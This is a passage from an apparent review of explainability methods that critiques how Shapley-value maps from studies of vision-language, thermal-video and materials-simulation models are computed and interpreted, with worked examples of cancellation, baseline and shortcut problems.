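The reported accuracy figures make it hard to read the first column as evidence that the models neglect the image. In another test, the models had to choose which of two captions fitted a photograph, with the captions in random order. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral got all 100 right with a text share of 96%. If the wrong captions came from other photographs, as in the earlier MM-SHAP tests, nothing in the wording reveals the right one, so the model must have used the image every time.

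One likely reason is the prompt. It asks which caption is correct and ends with "The correct answer is: (", so the next token should be A or B. Without those words, the model might not produce a letter. Suppose the probability of the right letter is 0 if any of nine prompt words is hidden, 0.5 if all nine are visible, and 1 if the patch with the relevant object is visible too. The patch determines whether the answer is A or B, but its share is only 5%, and the text share is 95%.

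A better output to explain would be the difference between the logits of A and B. Words that only make the model produce a letter should raise both logits about equally, so they would get little credit. This would also make the comparison with the older models fairer, because their caption ratings don't depend on an instruction to answer with a letter.

The second conclusion, about explanations, has a different problem. The method averages signed ratios over the output tokens before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose an output has two tokens, and the text contributes +0.8 and the image +0.2 to the first, while the text contributes −0.6 and the image +0.4 to the second. The averages are +0.1 for the text and +0.3 for the image, which gives a text share of 25%, although the text had the larger effect on both tokens.

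Explanations are longer than answers, so positive and negative values have more chance to cancel when they are averaged. Parcalabescu and Frank say that length doesn't explain their result, because their method keeps the numbers of patches and input words similar. That controls for the number of cells but not for cancellation. Taking absolute values before averaging would show how much of the drop remains without it.

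Some of the article's smaller claims also differ from the published figures. The article says the image's extra influence is larger when a model reasons before answering than when it explains its answer afterwards, but on these questions the opposite is true for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. It also says the text share rises on a version of another dataset that has fewer language cues, but its table shows no change for one model and small falls for the other three.

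### Which patches support the answer?

Zhu and colleagues make the narrower claim that their maps show which parts of an image support a particular answer. They divide the image into 12 by 12 patches, run the model on 1,000 randomly masked copies, and train a small network to predict the likelihood of the answer from which patches are visible. They then calculate the Shapley values from the small network, which runs much faster than the original model. Even so, one map takes about 150 seconds on four graphics cards.

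The map may depend on the small network's predictions for pictures unlike those in its training data. If the random copies hide each patch with probability 1/2, nearly all of them show between 54 and 90 patches. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of visible patches, so about three-quarters of the weight falls on pictures outside that range.

The deletion test supports at least the ranking. For a question about a traffic light, erasing the top-ranked 10% of the picture lowered the likelihood by about 0.6, while erasing the bottom-ranked 80% hardly changed it. Averages over a larger collection showed the same pattern. The test fills the erased areas with an average of the neighbouring pixels, which is not the fill used to produce the maps, so a map is less likely to pass this test by accident than most of the tests in section eight.

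Zhu and colleagues also asked 60 people to mark the three patches that mattered most to their own answers. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the map's top patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest patch people marked, compared with 3.6 for a rival method. These distances measure the map's plausibility to people rather than its faithfulness to the model.

The failures are more informative. The model missed a remote control in a woman's hand, and the map highlighted her wrist. It reported a car where there was only a truck, and the map highlighted the truck. The second map suggests that the model mistook the truck for a car, which an analyst can check by hiding the truck and asking the model again.

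When someone asks about an object that isn't in the picture, the map is scattered. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the model examines the whole image before answering "no". But the model may also answer "no" to a blank picture. The likelihood of that answer would then barely differ between the blank and the full picture, so the shares would add up to almost zero and the map may show mostly noise.

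They also calculated the likelihood from the model's intermediate layers and made a map for each. In two examples, the maps for later layers concentrated on the relevant object, and those layers gave better answers. These maps show which patches affect the answer read out at a given layer, but not how the layer uses those patches, so they don't support a claim about internal reliance.

### Does PixelSHAP reveal what models focus on?

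PixelSHAP uses objects instead of patches. One network detects the objects and another outlines them. Goldshmidt argues that objects are more meaningful than patches and require fewer runs, and that the method can check whether a model uses relevant objects rather than spurious cues.

The choice of cells makes that last use doubtful. PixelSHAP hides only what the detector has found, so everything else stays visible in every coalition and gets no credit. If a model recognises a husky by the snow, but the detector returns only the dog, the map can't show the snow's influence. A watermark or a hospital tag would also be missed unless the detector picked it out as an object.

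The method also uses few samples. It first hides each object on its own, then adds some random combinations. Goldshmidt justifies this by citing earlier work on text prompts, where the one-at-a-time results had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. In photographs, hiding objects one at a time misses redundant ones, such as two buses when the question is "Is there a bus?"

To test the method, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o a set of photographs with labelled objects, and asked it to write a question about each and name the object needed to answer it. A map succeeds if it ranks that object first. This table gives the success rates for the best way of hiding objects:

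| Source of the ranking | Success rate | Gain over central object |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23 points |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B Vision | 53% | 15 points |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 50% | 12 points |
| Always the central object | 37% | – |
| Always the largest object | 23% | – |

The paper reports a gain of 23 to 30 points "across models", but that range covers only the two commercial ones.

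The larger problem, as with the outlined objects in section three, is that the test assumes the model relies on the right object, which is what the method is supposed to find out. If LLaVA answered a question by relying on the wrong object, a faithful map would count as a failure. Goldshmidt suggests that the commercial models score higher because they attend more precisely. That may be right, but the scores could also differ because the maps for the weaker models are worse or because those models vary their wording more.

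Painting over an object's exact outline leaves a silhouette, while a rectangle can hide parts of neighbouring objects. The best of the methods compared used a rectangle but left the neighbouring objects visible. For GPT-4o, plain rectangles changed the answers more than this method did (similarity dropped by 30 points, against 28) but found the target less often (53% against 61%), so a larger effect on the answer did not mean a better map.

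PixelSHAP can support a claim about which detected object changes the wording of the answer most when the analyst covers it. That can be useful for a commercial model that allows no other access, but it is much less than the claim in the paper's title.

### A thermal camera and a six-by-eight grid

In *Representation Is Not Enough*, Deb, Sharma and Salekin (2026) are more careful about what their maps mean. They trained a system to detect stress in thermal video, using recordings of 67 people, 25 of whom had opioid use disorder. The system reached an AUROC of 0.938 on people who were not in the training data. They draw their main conclusions from comparing training sets and participants, and the Shapley maps are supplementary.

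Each map has 48 cells in a fixed grid of six rows and eight columns, plus one extra cell for the whole frame. Each cell covers 25 consecutive frames, and hiding it sets its features to zero in all three of the system's image encoders. The researchers first subtract each participant's average features, so zero represents that person's average rather than a blacked-out region. The value function is the logit for stress, and each map uses 256 paired coalitions, or about five per cell.

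Deb and colleagues made maps for 54 clips from 14 people who were not in the training data, choosing the clips without regard to the system's confidence. They averaged within each person first, so that people with more clips did not count more. Replacing the five highest-ranked cells changed the logit by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.15 for five random cells. When they drew new coalitions, the average ranking of the cells had a correlation of 0.83 with the original. The shares also added up almost perfectly, which they rightly describe as a check of the software and not of the explanation.

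Random cells are a weak comparison because some may contain no part of the body, so even a map that only marked where the person sat could do better than random. Comparing the top cells with other cells on the body would be a better test. The correlation of 0.83 is for averages over all the clips, and single maps are probably less stable. The whole-frame cell also shows the same body as the small cells, so hiding a small cell removes only part of the information about that region.

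Deb and colleagues limit their conclusions. They write that the grid is "not an anatomical atlas", because a cell stays in place while the person moves. After the researchers remove the background, a cell that never contains the person holds only zeros. A large attribution there may mean that the system responds to the edge of the silhouette or to the pattern of empty cells, but it can't mean that the system measured the temperature of the wall.

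Deb and colleagues found an example in two clips of one participant doing the same stressful task. The system gave a stress probability of 0.94 for one clip and 0.16 for the other. In the second clip's map, two cells at the right edge of the frame contributed −1.63 and −0.73, outweighing the strongest cell in favour of stress, at +0.69. They call this a potential shortcut. In another participant's misclassified clip, the strongest opposing cell was on or near the lower torso, so the edge can't explain every error. Moving the silhouette within the frame and running the system again would directly test whether the system uses this shortcut.

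The average maps for people with and without opioid use disorder look different. Deb and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about the system's behaviour rather than a finding about bodies. That is sensible with 14 people, especially since each of the five participants they examined individually had a different strongest cell.

The main text is worded less carefully in one place, where it states that KernelSHAP "confirms localized trajectories carry the evidence". The checks support only the weaker claim that some cells affect this system's score much more than randomly chosen cells do.

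### Highlighted regions that don't fit the prediction

Ehrich, May and Eder (2025) had less success with their maps in *Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data*. They simulated blocks of copper-nickel alloy under friction and trained a network to recognise how the metal deforms. The network takes a picture of a slice through the block and metadata such as the nickel content, pressure and time. It predicts both the current state and the state at the end of the simulation.

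Ehrich and colleagues used a partition-based version of SHAP for the image and kept the metadata fixed to save computation. They don't state the number of regions or the budget. Many maps highlighted sensible features, such as heavily deformed areas that counted against the class for purely elastic behaviour. But the highlighted regions often didn't fit the predicted class, and the researchers found it difficult to form a coherent explanation even when they also considered the metadata's SHAP values.

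A correct map can produce a mismatch of this kind. Suppose the metadata add 5 to the logit of class X and nothing to that of class Y, while the picture subtracts 1 from X and adds 2 to Y. The network predicts X by 4 to 2, but a correct map of the picture shows it lowering the logit of X and raising that of Y. This looks like one of the published examples, in which the picture suggested one type of deformation but the network predicted another with the metadata included.

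The researchers also removed each input in turn, which gave a much clearer result. Accuracy for the final state hardly changed without the pictures but fell sharply without the metadata. For the current state, removing either input reduced accuracy by about 40%. The image maps for the final state therefore explain an input that barely affects the network's accuracy, and they will look just as vivid as the others if the software scales the colours to each map's largest value.

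The metadata were enough because, in the training data, only simulations of pure copper ended in the elastic state. The network could therefore learn to predict that state from the nickel content and the pressure. A map made by hiding parts of the picture while keeping the metadata fixed can't reveal this shortcut.
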